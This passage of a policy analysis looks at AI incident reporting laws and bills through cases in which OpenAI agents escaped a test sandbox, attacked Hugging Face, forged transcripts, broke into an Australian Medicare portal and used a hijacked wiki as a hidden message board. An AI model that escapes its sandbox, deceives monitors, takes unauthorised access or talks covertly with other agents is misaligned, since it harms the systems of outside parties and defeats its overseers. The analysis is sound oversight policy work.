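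The public won't see the reports either. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so journalists will have no right to know whether a particular company reported a particular incident. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York asks for the same four items, the attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens can't sue under it. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, an alert the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote before the final amendments, is the source for the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that those amendments gave the financial regulator broad authority to write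 and enforce rules. The regulator could therefore require fuller reports than the statute does.

California is still adding to its law. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a separate bill, SB 813, that sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. On November 18 his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

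### Did the July test count?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal OpenAI test, and people have disagreed about whether SB 53 covers such tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is more careful, concluding only that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report.

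SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require someone to have suffered harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth, the clause on deceiving the developer, could apply. It has three parts, all of which must be true:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The falsified transcripts have since made the answer clearer, though a lawyer for OpenAI could still reply that the known forgeries were obvious trials, aimed at a scorer that didn't exist.
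2. **It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.** OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception or an attack on another company. KQED's version is therefore too strong, since the law excludes tests for deception, not every test.
3. **The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was limited and a long way from mass injury. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" in August, which comes close to conceding the point, though the statute doesn't use that term.

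So the incident may have fallen outside the law, more because of the third part than because it was a test. The third part makes little sense as a condition for a short report. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need a report to find out whether an incident shows increased risk. The law in effect requires the company to finish that assessment first, and a company that would rather not report can decide that the incident shows no increased risk. SB 53 therefore requires a paragraph of text only once there is something like the confidence needed to halt a model.

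Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the attack they have publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The state might also learn of an internal test through a second route in SB 53. Every three months, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty depends on a risk assessment and there is no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer of them.

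European law is equally unclear. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before a company puts them on the market, which seems to exclude the research model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and the code of practice mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. If that clause applied, OpenAI's five days to report began no later than July 20, when it matched its records with Hugging Face's. The report would go to the AI Office, not to the public.

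Deadlines would have mattered more in June. If the activity behind the June 27 alert had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30 and California's 15-day deadline on July 12, the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report on June 30 could have helped stop the attack only if an official had read it and taken the activity more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did.

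### What an entry in an incident database means

Officials who want to know whether something has happened before often turn to a public database. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, which its editors review and group into incidents. The OECD's monitor collects news articles automatically, and software summarizes each event and labels it an "incident" or a "hazard". Both are good places to find cases, but neither sends anyone to look at logs.

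The monitor's software can produce odd results. OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* covers President Donald Trump's response to a question about a deadly attack on a school in Minab, which the entry attributes to the Pentagon. Trump suggested that someone might have made the images of the attack with AI. The software described the AI's involvement as "speculative" but still classified the event as an AI hazard.

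That may be correct under the monitor's rules, because AI images of an attack could plausibly do harm. But the entry rests on a suggestion by Trump, whose government stood accused and who gained if people doubted the pictures. If the images were genuine, someone had used the existence of AI to cast doubt on real evidence, which is nearly the reverse of the danger the entry describes. An official who counts the entry as another case of AI disinformation has unknowingly accepted his claim.

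OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* has a different fault, which is inconsistent classification. It concerns the Bullfrog, a machine gun that aims itself at drones, and lists three articles from October 1 and 2, 2025, that appear, judging by their headlines, to be versions of one story. The software classified the event as a hazard based on the first article and as an incident based on the other two, and the entry as a whole is labelled an incident. The explanation includes the gun's jamming in testing, which "could lead to harm", but the OECD defines something that could lead to harm as a hazard.

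The OECD warns on both pages that their contents don't represent its official views. An official can sensibly use such an entry as a list of links and start from the earliest article. Quoting the label in a briefing paper gives an automatic classification the OECD's authority, which the OECD has been careful to withhold.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down dangerous AI systems. A news report on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), says they did so in light of the admission.

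The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped the afternoon of July 13, but Hugging Face didn't disclose the break-in until July 16. The sponsors had evidently written most of the bill before they could have known about the incident, so the incident can only have affected when they introduced it. OpenAI's news made it a good week to do so. That isn't improper, but officials shouldn't read the bill as a considered response to what happened.

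The bill covers large companies that sell access to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to slow, restrict or shut down those systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

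Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill itself, the Secretary can act only once an incident has occurred, not on what a system might do. But the incident can be less than a catastrophe, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

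The July attack might not have qualified. The bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would use that omission in its defense. The bill also describes covered companies by the technology they sell to others, so it's doubtful whether it applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

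A bigger problem is that the bill requires a company to preserve its model weights and telemetry (the data its systems record about their own operation) only after it receives an order. The Secretary can give that order only after deciding that an incident occurred. The easiest precaution therefore comes after the finding that requires the most evidence, some of which may be in the telemetry. The Secretary could subpoena records earlier, but a subpoena can't recover what a company has already deleted. A duty to preserve records on reasonable suspicion, separate from any shutdown, would fix this with little burden.

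Moran had drafted another bill in June, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that comes closer to fitting the threshold. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that circumvented safeguards or obtained unauthorized access to systems. The exemption for tests is much narrower. It applies only if the test was designed to elicit the behavior and alone did so, the model wasn't in production use, and the behavior didn't indicate what the model would do in production. The bill also covers near misses that caused no harm because of a third party's conduct or "other fortuity". The July attack would probably have been reportable, and perhaps the events of June 27 too.

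### The Medicare breach

Reporting rules depend on a company noticing an incident, deciding to tell someone, and telling someone who is paying attention. All three steps went wrong in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, and nobody noticed.

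| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI apparently hadn't found the breach, which came to light in a review of "billions" of past runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI's security team had a record of it but hadn't told Australia |
| September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox for security tips |
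| September 11 to 15 | 4 days | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked whether the weakness was real |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator only heard of the email nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. The length of time is accurate, but "waited" suggests that the company knew throughout. According to the documents, it had known for at least 29 days, and its failure in the 54 days before that was in monitoring. The two faults need different remedies, since a disclosure deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company look for breaches. OpenAI had also recorded the breach two weeks before its August 26 report on Hugging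 Face, so it published a long account of one intrusion while a foreign government remained unaware of another.

The early coverage also missed a detail about the damage that OpenAI had told the victim but left out of its public account. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an article on a small technology site, pointed out that OpenAI's public account didn't support this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in a September 10 email, made public later, that the model had managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". Albanese was substantially right, though "files" made it sound like more. Both sides agreed there was no evidence of access to patients' records.

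The Australian government used the wrong threshold when it delayed sharing the news. Services Australia checked the weakness for several days before the news went further up. That much checking would be sensible before taking Medicare offline, but forwarding an unconfirmed email to the country's cyber security coordinator has almost no downside, and other agencies could have used the time if OpenAI's agent had found similar weaknesses elsewhere. In the messages, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, so the government, like the company, was thinking about publicity.

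### Does punishing disclosure produce silence?

OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia apparently hadn't noticed, and the prime minister responded with a public rebuke. Other companies will have seen that. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Companies have more reason to hide an incident when they are unlikely to get caught. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and getting caught hiding it costs $50 million. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 10/50, or 20%. For the Hugging Face attack, that chance was close to certain because the victim had the evidence. For the Medicare breach, it was probably low, so that disclosure,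 though late, is better evidence of good faith than the more famous Hugging Face disclosure.

Making developers liable for the damage changes this calculation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a September 30 hearing on rogue AI agents, where the Senate subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". If the damage comes to $100 million, disclosure costs $110 million and getting caught costs $150 million, so hiding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 73%. Liability on its own therefore makes developers less willing to admit incidents, but it also gives them a strong reason to prevent them, which may be worth more than the lost disclosures. To bring the break-even point back to 20%, the penalty for concealment would have to rise from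 $50 million to $450 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, although a company caught hiding an incident would suffer in other ways too.

Disclosure already carries legal risk. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order against further intrusions, not money, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hawley said Sam Altman had declined the subcommittee's invitation to appear.

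METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He discussed the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Companies have privately given METR some of its evidence about the industry, so METR would be among the first to notice if they became more guarded.

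The opposite argument is that voluntary disclosure lets companies control how incidents are described. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* observes that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what reaches government officials. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face left out the earlier alerts, and its public account of the Medicare breach left out the test file. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, which came to light in September after OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and one account imitated an administrator's name by substituting a Cyrillic letter.

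A company's silence is equally hard to interpret. KQED listed Meta among the developers that had revealed no such events in July, but warned that this didn't mean none had occurred. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web.

The evidence for the second argument is stronger because it rests on actual events, while nobody can point to the disclosures that fear prevented. This comparison is partly unfair, since successful concealment leaves no examples. Still, the first argument supports protecting companies from the consequences of reporting, which is a narrower policy than making reports voluntary. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

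Moran's reporting bill is meant to separate the two. Reporting would be compulsory, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, but nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it. The company would still be liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from independent information, but often only the company has the information. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 alert under this bill, and a state later wanted to sue over the decision to keep the test running, OpenAI could argue that the state was using protected information. The state would answer that it could subpoena the original logs, because OpenAI hadn't created them for the report. A court might well agree, but the bill would be better if it explicitly allowed states to use such records.

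Governments can also make concealment less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets members of the public report incidents. In Fortune, Helen Toner suggests borrowing a practice from banking, where regulators place "resident examiners" in the offices of major banks. In the calculation above, an examiner who raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 80% would make disclosure cheaper than concealment, even with the $100 million in damages. An examiner at OpenAI in late June could also have asked why agents in a hacking test were leaving messages for one another, before anyone decided whether that was a critical safety incident.
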